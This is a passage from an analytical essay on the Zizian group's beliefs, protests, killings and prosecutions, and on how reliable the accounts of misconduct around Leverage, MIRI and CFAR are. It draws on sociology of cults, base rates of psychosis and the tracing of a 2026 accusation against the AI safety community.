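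LaSota's circle went well beyond refusing to pay. Brennan describes them as believing in an obscure version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened. Functional decision theory doesn't imply this. Refusing a demand is different from attacking the person who makes it, and whether either works depends on who makes the threat and how they will respond.

LaSota also believed that a brain contains two selves, one in each hemisphere, which can differ in character. Members tried to put one half of the brain to sleep while the other stayed awake. Dolphins sleep this way, but there is no good evidence that people can, and Brennan thinks the practice probably made members less able to reason. CFAR's internal double crux technique used a milder form of this idea as a useful fiction, but some people came to take this picture of the mind literally, as happened with the "demons"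 at Leverage.

The group's third important belief was that people have absolute duties to animals. Many philosophers think killing animals for food is seriously wrong, and most of them still live peacefully among people who eat meat. LaSota allegedly called for "Nuremberg trials" for meat eaters. If eating meat is a crime on that scale, nearly everyone is guilty, including most rationalists. A person who believes this and also believes in always escalating will see enemies almost everywhere and find it very hard to back down. The theory of two selves could make this worse, because members might blame their doubts on the other half of the brain.

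### The protest of November 2019

On November 15, 2019, LaSota, Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Leatham drove to Westminster Woods, a camp in Occidental, California, to protest at a CFAR alumni reunion. They wore Guy Fawkes masks and accused CFAR's leaders of corruption and transphobia. Other members of the community told Mint that tensions had peaked that year after CFAR dismissed the group's supposed research on half-brain sleep.

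The protesters had come in several vehicles, including a box truck and a shuttle bus, and used them to block the way in and out, a police spokeswoman told the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Her account is relayed in LessWrong's *Westminster Woods Protest*, a wiki page with a warning that an AI wrote most of its text. According to Mojave, alumni arrived to find police cars, a SWAT team and a helicopter, and officers turned them away.

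Viliam says the rationalists called the police. Somebody also falsely reported that one of the protesters had a gun, which helps explain why so many officers came. It isn't clear from Viliam's remark who made that report, or whether the caller was lying or mistaken. The protesters were blocking the only way out of a camp, which was a good enough reason to call the police whether or not their complaints had merit. Police arrested the four, who then faced criminal charges.

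The protesters' 2019 complaints also need to be judged separately from the killings in 2022 and 2025, which don't show that any of the complaints were false. Trans people are unusually common among rationalists, but that doesn't show that CFAR treated them well.

In August 2022 the Coast Guard received word that LaSota had gone overboard in San Francisco Bay, and an Alaska newspaper printed her obituary. Authorities allege that she faked her death to evade the charges from the protest. That November, police saw her at the scene of an attack on a landlord in Vallejo, California.

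### Six deaths

The Independent carried the AP's list of the deaths in February 2026. Prosecutors have since brought charges over the two in Pennsylvania.

| When and where | Who died | Who faces charges | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, a member; police say landlord Curtis Lind shot her while members were attacking him | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty; Leatham's gave the AP no comment |
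| December 31, 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | She denies any involvement |
| January 17, 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | His lawyer gave the AP no comment |
| January 20, 2025, Coventry, Vermont | Border Patrol agent David Maland; Felix Bauckholt, a member, whom another agent shot | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death | Pleaded not guilty |

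Of the six people whose deaths have been linked to the group, two were members shot by people outside it. Members are accused of killing the other four.

Lind died shortly before he was due to testify about the 2022 attack. Courts had already postponed Dao and Leatham's trial several times, and in February 2026 Dao's lawyer said the case was on hold for hearings on competency to stand trial.

On June 24, 2026, three and a half years after Michelle Zajko's parents were killed in Pennsylvania, district attorney Tanner Rouse announced charges against her that included first-degree murder and conspiracy. ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) reports the evidence he described. Rita Zajko had texted her daughter an apology for the rift between them. Hours later, a car pulled up, at least two people got out, and a recording picked up a voice saying "Mom". Investigators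 matched ballistic evidence from the house to shell casings behind Michelle Zajko's home in Vermont. They also say they found a list on her phone of things that had gone wrong in the killing, such as leaving casings behind.

Rouse said he had no doubt that Zajko was at least partly responsible, but he also said there was no "smoking gun". Police had not found the weapon, and Rouse did not know who had been with her. In an open letter in April 2025, Zajko wrote that she did not murder her parents. According to an AP story carried by WTOP, she has also suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. That explanation would have to account for the people on the recording. Rouse listed a lot of evidence, but so far the public has only the prosecution's description of it.

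Authorities in Vermont had been watching Youngblut and Bauckholt for several days after a hotel employee reported their black tactical clothing and an apparent gun. Agents then stopped their car on Interstate 91. Prosecutors say that Youngblut got out and fired without warning, and that Bauckholt tried to draw a gun. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* reports that prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

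The defence disputes the official account of the stop. Agents had said they pulled the car over because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) describes a motion by Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, who wrote that agents already knew the visa was valid. According to Barth, more than half an hour after the stop they decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling", and the shooting followed. He also noted that some of the officers hired lawyers before investigators interviewed them. These claims don't show who fired first, but if Barth is right about the visa, a jury will have reason to examine the rest of the agents' account closely.

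That case is moving slowly. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that a hearing on September 28 was the first in a little over a year. Judge Christina Reiss said she would now supervise the exchange of evidence, and set another hearing for November 23.

### The case against LaSota

LaSota's own charges are much less serious. After the Zajkos' deaths, police found her at the same Pennsylvania hotel as Michelle Zajko and charged her with disorderly conduct and obstructing the investigation. Her lawyer disputed the charges, and she disappeared after making bail. On February 16, 2025, Maryland police arrested LaSota, Zajko and another member, Daniel Blank. The three were living in box trucks on private land near Frostburg, and the state charged them with trespassing and with gun and drug offences. Zajko also faces a federal charge of lying to a Vermont gun dealer, and is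 accused of supplying guns that Youngblut and Bauckholt used.

A federal grand jury indicted LaSota in June 2025 for possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive. *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian report based partly on Fenton's coverage, says the weapons included a .50-calibre rifle and the maximum sentence is 15 years. LaSota has pleaded not guilty and argues that the charge violates her constitutional right to bear arms.

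AP reported in March 2026 that Judge James Bredar had ordered a competency evaluation at her lawyer's request. On November 12 she told him she wanted to represent herself, complaining of abuse in detention and poor access to her documents. He warned her it would be "a big mistake", but she went ahead. The trial is due in late January 2027.

Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* is openly hostile to the group but adds some details from the court file. The state case against LaSota was suspended in August, and Blank has been out on bond since February. In October LaSota's lawyer asked for her release, noting that she had already spent about 20 months in custody. The lawyer estimated that the sentencing guidelines would suggest 15 to 21 months if a jury convicted her. LaSota, whom authorities describe as the group's leader, may therefore already have served most of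 the likely sentence for the only federal crime they have charged her with.

### Did the community produce the group?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of CFAR's board, told reporters in a story carried by Mint that LaSota "clearly had a lot of unique and extreme ideas" before she met the rationalists, and that many of them "clearly didn't come from us". He has an interest in saying so, but it's plausible for some of the ideas, since nobody at MIRI or CFAR was calling for trials of meat eaters. It is less convincing for decision theory, where LaSota's circle was distorting ideas that MIRI's own researchers had developed.

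Ben Pace, who co-founded the current version of LessWrong, said that openness to strange ideas had let many smart people build communities that couldn't exist elsewhere. But he conceded that it could also give people who were unwelcome elsewhere, for good reasons, "a space to behave badly together". He said someone like LaSota would not be welcome now, and wished the community had banned her "far earlier". He also wondered whether radical parts of the social justice movement had influenced the group.

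An earlier ban might have made it harder for LaSota to find followers, but it could not have stopped people from reading her blog. Daniel Blank's father says his son joined Berkeley's rationalist circles because he wanted to do good and didn't know how, and that he made friends there. Blank cut off contact with his family in about 2023, years after LaSota's break with CFAR. CFAR could keep her out of its workshops, but it could not control who met whom in the wider community.

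Blank's father thinks the group has "programmed" his son. Brennan argues nearly the opposite, that belief influenced members more than coercion did. Brennan writes that the group defended its decision theory seriously and coherently for years before anyone turned violent, and that several members committed violence when nobody was in a position to control them. Brennan's main example is Snyder, who before his arrest seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

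That example is weaker than it looks. Snyder and Youngblut went to the same school and had applied for a marriage licence, so he may have had close personal ties to the group without knowing LaSota. He also hasn't been convicted of anything, so both the alleged crime and any motive inferred from it are uncertain. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members and its members tend to cut off old friends.

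If the belief was enough by itself, as Brennan's case implies, it is also hard to explain why years of argument came before the violence. By late 2022 the members were isolated, some faced charges, and one was officially dead. Brennan agrees that isolation probably made the beliefs seem more plausible. The most likely explanation is that members used the beliefs to decide how to act in confrontations, which their way of life kept producing.

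Someone familiar with the group told Brennan that its members lived in a story in which they mattered and every action had great meaning, so a gunfight with the police and an argument about the dishes could seem about equally important. Other rationalists also believed that the future was at stake, but mostly responded by learning to program or giving money to charity. Jessica Taylor, who knew some of the Zizians and had once feared retaliation herself for criticising MIRI, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts still "outsource their thinking to others", "but not to the typical authorities".

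Both readings are partly right. The community helps explain why LaSota's followers were in Berkeley, why they took an abstract theory of threats so seriously, and why others took so long to turn her away, but it does much less to explain the violence. CFAR alone had hundreds of workshop alumni, and far more people had read the Sequences, while the group had about ten known members. Ideas that so many people hold harmlessly can't be the main cause, though they may raise a very small risk for a few people who are already isolated and desperate.

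The case is mostly evidence about who came to MIRI and CFAR and how staff dealt with them. Nobody has accused either organisation of any part in the deaths, the first of which came three years after the protest. As with Brent Dill, people at CFAR felt uneasy about someone before the organisation had a reliable way to act on their concerns. CFAR has since increased security and tightened its standards of behaviour at events. The killings are not evidence of how MIRI treated its researchers or whether CFAR's managers should have debugged their staff.

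Viliam looked for an avoidable mistake by the community and couldn't find one. Brennan suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", which rule out acts such as murder even when there seems to be a really good argument for them. Yudkowsky had recommended the same thing in 2008 in the Sequences, the community's founding text. LaSota's followers, who took decision theory seriously, could have found a rule against killing people there.

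## How far the accounts can be checked

Apart from a few policies and messages, the record of life at Leverage, MIRI and CFAR consists mostly of what people remember and were willing to say. Investigators in the Zizian cases could match shell casings and search a phone, but nobody has comparable evidence of what a manager asked an employee in a debugging session or what an executive meant by a remark in 2017.

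### Who can speak, and who judges

Most of the disputed conversations were between two people, and often only one of them has written about what was said. Taylor and Soares have both written about theirs, so readers can at least see what they agree on. When Taylor quotes an unnamed member of the community, nobody can ask that person for their account.

Because it is unclear who belonged to the community, denials are as hard to assess as accusations. Anyone could test a claim about CFAR's staff by asking roughly a dozen people, but a claim about people "around" CFAR might concern any of several hundred workshop alumni, or their housemates, and nobody has a list of them. A staff member who denies such a claim can vouch only for the people they knew.

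The people best placed to judge a complaint usually had ties to those involved. One member of CFAR's dispute panel worked for CFAR. Habryka, who ran the forum where most of the accounts appeared, had investigated a grant to CFAR. Salamon agreed to be an intermediary for Leverage's former employees in the same month that Taylor's post criticised Salamon's own conduct. These ties don't prove that anyone judged unfairly, and a complete stranger would have understood much less. But a witness deciding whether to speak would have had to consider who was friends with whom.

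Fear and exit agreements make silence hard to interpret. If only a few former employees complain, the rest may have been content, or they may have promised not to criticise the organisation or still needed references from it. Taylor gives further reasons for staying silent in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She cared about her former colleagues and didn't want to hurt them, and she thinks she experienced "betrayal blindness", the psychologist Jennifer Freyd's term for hiding evidence of an institution's betrayal from oneself. This may well be true of her, but a reader can't apply the idea to anyone else, because a person who reports no mistreatment may have been treated well.

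Anonymity gets more people to speak but makes what they say harder to check. BayAreaHuman, who wrote the first public list of claims about Leverage, said the original sources did not want to be identified. The post therefore had to keep its claims too general to trace to any one person, leaving out the dates, names and quotations a reader would need to check them. BayAreaHuman believed that several dozen people had heard the same things directly from multiple members. But thirty people who all heard something from the same four members would add no witnesses beyond those four.

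### How one account shapes the next

Taylor openly relied on Curzi's account to prompt her memory, writing that having another person's account "really helps." This is a sensible way to recall things, but it makes the resemblance between MIRI and Leverage less impressive. Taylor mostly wrote about subjects Curzi had already raised, so she was more likely to mention a feature of MIRI if Leverage had something similar.

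Their symptoms overlap because both compared themselves with the same list of cult after-effects. Two people matching a broad list is weaker evidence of a common cause than two people independently describing the same unusual symptom.

Conversation can also change what witnesses believe they saw. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologists Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people films of the same event from different angles, so each saw some details the other could not. Of those who discussed the event with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they had only heard about. Former members of Leverage and MIRI, like the people who defended the organisations, had years to talk things over among themselves.

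One check is to look for complaints made before the witnesses influenced each other. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), the sociologist Eileen Barker describes a British criminal case in which several women said a guru had raped them while claiming to heal them. Barker founded Inform, a charity that collects information about minority religions. The defence said that an American father had organised a conspiracy against the guru and that Inform had helped by introducing witnesses to one another. Barker accepted that the introductions could have altered how some of them saw events, but Inform had received complaints about the guru long before the father's daughter had heard of him. After one jury failed to agree, a second trial ended with a ten-year sentence.

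Some of the evidence from Berkeley also predates Curzi's essay, so the essay can't have influenced it. Vassar's message to Davis about the frequency of breakdowns dates from October 2017, the first formal complaint against Dill from January 2018, and MIRI's published secrecy policy from that November. The evidence for the rule that MIRI's researchers should not ask each other about their projects consists of memories that people wrote down in 2021. An email or notes from early 2017 would do more to settle that dispute than further recollections.

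The accounts also contain errors, some of which were later corrected. Taylor first heard that somebody close to CFAR had told the police that the masked protesters of 2019 had a gun, which was false. Her post now says that the camp's administrators, not CFAR's people, called in the SWAT team, though a CFAR executive had previously called the police about the group. Viliam's later summary still says the rationalists called the police. Both versions may be partly true, given the earlier call, but a reader who sees only the summary will blame CFAR for more than Taylor now does. Taylor says the original story made her more afraid of how institutions might respond to whistle-blowers, so the rumour apparently helped to keep her quiet.

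### What research on former members has found

Sociologists have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust people who leave controversial religious groups. Michael Langone directed an American organisation critical of cults. His paper *The Two "Camps" of Cultic Studies* describes how scholars split in the 1980s into groups that critics labelled "pro-cultists" and "anti-cultists". Langone thought much of the conflict came from differing judgements about facts that nobody had adequately measured.

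The sociologist David Bromley did the most to explain how a leaver's story can be shaped. In a 1998 book he reserved the word "apostate" for someone who leaves during a bitter conflict and joins the group's organised opponents, as distinct from ordinary defectors and whistle-blowers. Apostates have to explain to their new allies why they ever belonged to the group, and a story of deception or captivity does this well. In earlier work, he and Anson Shupe had gone further, treating leavers' "atrocity tales" mainly as weapons in a public campaign and setting aside whether they were true.

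Curzi and Taylor don't fit Bromley's description of an apostate very well. There was no organised movement against MIRI or Leverage for them to join, and Taylor published on the community's own forum, where many readers admired the people she was criticising. She also praised some of her time at MIRI and rejected the word "cult". The closest thing to an opposing group was Vassar's circle, which had been criticising MIRI and CFAR for years, and Taylor has admitted wanting to protect Vassar. Bromley's work is therefore a good reason to ask whom a witness was writing for, but not to dismiss the testimony.

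Lewis Carter, another sociologist, objected that researchers who define all apostates as hostile end up ignoring moderate former members, who combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's detachment. On this view, some of the most useful witnesses to CFAR are people who left but neither broke with it completely nor needed to defend it. Sabien, for example, left on cool terms and rejected several of PhoenixFriend's complaints, but confirmed the one about compulsory circling. He had no obvious reason to invent that combination.

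Benjamin Zablocki tested leavers' reliability by comparing 105 people who had left new religious communities with 176 who were still believers and 109 members of non-religious communes. The leavers' answers were no less consistent than those of the other two groups. According to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia, Zablocki presented the work at a conference in 1996, and Langone considered it the first study of whether the so-called atrocity tales were true.

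Zablocki's result counts against dismissing Curzi's account because she left, or preferring a current employee's word to hers. It does not show that any particular account is right, since someone can give the same mistaken answer twice. The believers and leavers he studied were answering a researcher's questions, whereas the people who wrote on LessWrong chose whether to take part and what to discuss, and could read one another's answers first.

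An English judge, Lord Justice Ward, faced a similar problem in a 1995 custody case involving the Children of God, a religious group then known as The Family. He heard angry former members and loyal current ones, and distrusted both to some extent. When one former member gave very emotional evidence, Ward looked for confirmation elsewhere. He thought another was making the group look as bad as she could, but concluded that "even stripping away layers of blackness, the picture still remains black". One should read the accounts from Berkeley in roughly the same way. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for support from someone without that motive. Soares, for instance, had no reason to invent the closed projects that he confirmed.

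### Checking testimony against observation

Barker made the most thorough attempt to combine different kinds of evidence. In the 1970s she began to study the Unification Church, whose members, called Moonies by outsiders, were widely believed to be brainwashed. She chose interviewees at random from a list of the church's British members and talked to many of them for eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups, lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and sought out former members and opponents.

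She also followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop near London in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. Accounts from converts or their parents could not have revealed this, because they left out nearly everyone who attended a workshop without joining. The accounts of CFAR have the same gap, since hardly any of its hundreds of workshop alumni have taken part in the public argument. A researcher with CFAR's alumni list could ask a random sample in interviews what happened to them, including whether any staff member had pressed them to do psychological work they didn't want.

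Barker found that every party tended to select the facts that suited it. Members kept quiet about scandals, opponents ignored anything good, and journalists preferred what was shocking. At a meeting of a British anti-cult group, four former members of different movements said they had joined because they liked the ideals and the people, and had later become disillusioned or moved on. Several relatives in the audience were furious, and one woman shouted that they didn't want to hear this. The anonymous former employee who defended Leverage made a similar complaint about rationalists who attributed every favourable report to brainwashing.

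Observers can miss things too. Barker and two colleagues once spent a day at Damanhur, a community in Italy, talking to members and watching them work. Months later she learned that the members had spent 14 years secretly digging a huge complex of temples into the mountain beneath them. The journalist Jennifer Kahn's stay at a CFAR workshop is good evidence about the crowding and the classes, but it could not have shown how managers treated staff the following week.

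### Were there more breakdowns than one would expect?

Barker often used suicide to explain why comparison matters. If newspapers report two or three suicides in an unpopular religious group, readers wonder what the group does to people. But newspapers rarely mention that someone who killed himself was an Anglican. The useful comparison is between the group's suicide rate and the rate among people of similar age and background, which might be higher.

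The same can be done, roughly, for the psychotic episodes around 2017. In 2017, James Kirkbride and colleagues reported that about 34 in every 100,000 people aged 16 to 35 in eastern England came to specialist services each year with a first episode of psychosis. Gregory Simon and colleagues used the records of five American health systems to estimate a rate of 86 per 100,000 among people aged 15 to 29. Their figure is higher partly because it counts any first recorded psychotic symptoms.

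Five hundred people observed for three years make 1,500 person-years. At a rate of 34 cases per 100,000 person-years, the expected number of cases is 0.51. Taylor's October 2021 post described at least five people: herself, three others who went into psychiatric institutions, and the man who went to jail. If *m* cases are expected and they occur independently, the chance of exactly *k* cases is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. The table below shows the sum of these chances for five or more cases.

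| Size of circle | Expected cases, English rate | Chance of five or more | Expected cases, American rate | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.3 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 1 in 50 | 3.9 | 1 in 3 |

Five episodes are either practically impossible by chance or nothing unusual, depending on the assumptions. The size of the circle matters most, and nobody knows the right size. Taylor wrote of the "social circle immediate to" the two organisations, which sounds more like 200 or 500 people than 1,500. If the calculation includes 1,500 people, it must also count every episode among them, including those of people Taylor had never met. She also pointed out that many mental health problems never become public.

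Restricting the count to employees makes the figures look worse for MIRI. If 60 people worked for MIRI or CFAR at some time during the three years, the American rate would predict about 0.15 cases among them. Taylor's two posts together imply at least three among MIRI's former staff, including her own. This is the most troubling comparison, but it is unreliable because she gave no dates for the other two cases, the figure of 60 is assumed, and with numbers this small, one misclassified case makes a big difference.

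The three people who entered psychiatric institutions may not all have been psychotic, since people are also admitted for severe depression or risk of suicide, and Taylor did not give a diagnosis for each of them. A stricter count, limited to people who have publicly described their own episode from 2017, includes Taylor, Davis, the man who went to jail and, since April 2026, plex. For a circle of 500, the chance of four or more episodes is about 1 in 500 at the English rate and 1 in 24 at the American one. Even this count isn't strictly comparable with the published rates, which cover only first episodes, while the reports include anyone who became psychotic.

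The estimate also depends on the comparison group. People who move to an expensive city, live precariously and take psychedelics probably have a higher risk of psychosis than the average young adult. Doubling the American rate to allow for this raises the chance of five cases in a circle of 500 from about 1% to 12%. But if people took more drugs or slept less because of the community they had joined, adjusting for drugs and sleep would hide extra cases that the community had partly caused.

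Finally, people noticed the cluster of episodes before they settled on its boundaries, MIRI's acquaintances from 2015 to 2018. If a hundred communities of 500 people each have a 1% chance of five cases in three years, about one of them will have such a cluster by chance, and people will write about that one. Plex's account, published nine years after the event, also shows how a count grows while people keep asking about it. Hardly anyone is asking the same question about the friends of a mathematics department, for example.

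Chance alone is a good explanation for the number of cases if the circle was large, but a rather poor one if it was small. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which episodes among close friends are not, and it can't distinguish between the proposed causes. Surveying everyone on a fixed list with the same questions, including ones about drug use and earlier illness, would be more useful than any further calculation.

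### Brennan's ten interviews

Brennan's account, published in August 2025, is the broadest attempt to explain why some groups went wrong. Brennan talked to ten people connected with various groups, and to others who knew the community's early days. *The scientific study of religion?* (Barker, 1995) discusses how researchers may affect the groups they study. The risk is greater when researchers belong to the same social circle, as Brennan does, because people know what a friend already thinks and who that friend will see next week.

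The most useful question was about daily life. People from troubled groups described spending all their time on philosophy, psychology and social dynamics, often the group's own. One remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled that someone intended to let down their comrades. People from demanding groups that turned out well had learned to drive, found a first programming job, or scrambled thirty eggs in a wok. Brennan concluded that groups did better when their activities put members in contact with the outside world, and worse when they spent very long hours examining members' minds and relationships.

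People doing psychological work may plausibly fare worse than people doing technical work because their mistakes are harder to detect. Running a program shows whether it works, but someone can keep believing a theory about a housemate's hidden motives almost regardless of what the housemate does. Hours of discussion can also make a small quarrel seem enormous. Leverage provides the best comparison because its teams shared a founder and a building. The people working on the Reserve cryptocurrency fared better than those doing psychology, but people had partly chosen their teams, and those with the most distress to work through may have chosen psychology.

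Other cases fit less well. Brennan lists building a giant dome at Burning Man among the healthy, outward-looking activities, but Black Lotus, whose leader allegedly committed abuse, was a Burning Man camp with a construction crew. MIRI's researchers worked on mathematics rather than each other's psychology, though after 2018 they kept most of their work from outside critics. CFAR focused heavily on psychology, yet Brennan considers it much healthier than Leverage. Brennan credits CFAR's short trials on outside volunteers, which suggests that the length of sessions and the possibility of failure matter more than the subject.

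Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a group that is falling apart has good reason to spend ten hours talking about itself. Brennan already knew which groups had ended badly when sorting them into inward-looking and outward-looking ones. In a stricter test, someone who didn't know how each group ended would describe its typical week, and the descriptions would then be checked against the outcomes. The test would have to include groups that quietly turned out well. Brennan says that the community keeps producing inward-looking groups and that most are merely "a (possibly fun) waste of time", so looking inward might raise the risk considerably and still be harmless in most cases.

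In a 2022 essay, Brennan had offered a different explanation, based on the "cultic milieu", the sociologist Colin Campbell's 1972 term for the loose world of unorthodox beliefs in which small groups constantly form and dissolve while interested people move from one to the next. Brennan didn't think the rationalist community as a whole belonged to it, since its members read economists and historians, not UFO enthusiasts. But Brennan thought the community attracted the same kind of person, someone who distrusts authority, wants to work things out alone and enjoys knowing what others don't, and that such people would sometimes drift into traditional Catholicism, chakras or summoning demons, however much they had read about clear thinking.

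If this is right, the strange beliefs at Leverage are better evidence of who came to Berkeley than of what anyone taught them there. Davis similarly argues that Vassar's friends had more breakdowns because of whom he befriended. The explanation doesn't account for abuse, though, because plenty of people believe in chakras and treat their colleagues decently. One could also easily apply it to any odd belief after the fact. To test it, one could follow new LessWrong readers and a group of similar programmers for ten years and count how many in each group took up some stigmatised belief.

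Neither explanation shows that rationalists are unusually prone to harmful groups. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm, but gives no comparable count for start-ups, theatre companies, churches or graduate schools. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", and Brennan leaves that possibility open. An abusive manager with a theory about demons is more likely to be written about than an abusive restaurant manager.

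Much of Brennan's advice would be sound even if inward-looking groups turned out to be only slightly more dangerous than others, because people can keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and make a few friends outside the group, without giving up much.

### Tracing a claim from October 2026

As AI safety became a larger political issue in 2026, the community's history reached readers who had never heard of CFAR. Gyges (2026) makes a very serious accusation in the title *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*. The first evidence Gyges gives for it is a September 13 post on X by roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee.

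Someone asked roon why leading figures in AI rarely answer people like Yudkowsky and Soares in public. Roon replied that people in the industry don't take them very seriously, and that "they're all so deep in their sex cult" and on their high horse that they don't realise how hard they have made it. Roon didn't name a victim, incident or date, or say whether the remark was based on anything seen first-hand. The remark reads as an insult in a longer complaint about how these people present themselves. Roon then called Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers and a good man.

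Gyges reproduces both remarks, to their credit, but broadens the claim. Roon's "they" could mean almost anyone around Yudkowsky and Soares. Gyges takes it to mean that Yudkowsky is in such a cult "and/or running" it, says that a fan-fiction author started it, and treats everyone else in AI safety as a smokescreen for its members. The headline then extends the claim to most of the field. None of these steps adds a new observation. Brennan, who did interview people, reports that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult and has consistently kept his distance from efforts to build the community.

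The accusations against Dill and those made by the women in Bloomberg's investigation concern particular men and particular acts, so they don't justify calling everybody a member of a sex cult. CFAR's panel failed because it didn't find out enough about one of those men, and the label makes it harder to work out who did what. It is also unfair both to people who have done nothing and to those who made specific complaints.

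The article's claims about influence are much easier to check. Gyges quotes a 2023 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in advanced AI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Anyone can look up the post and confirm that Altman wrote it, so a reader could accept that part of the article and still reject the headline.

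Other hostile commentary avoids the problem by criticising ideas instead of private lives. A writer at Talking Points Memo, an American political site, calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and worries that so many people who warn about AI come from that world. The writer admits to lacking expertise in AI and cautions that AI could still be dangerous even if the ideas are absurd. Readers can judge this argument because Yudkowsky and the others have published their ideas at great length.
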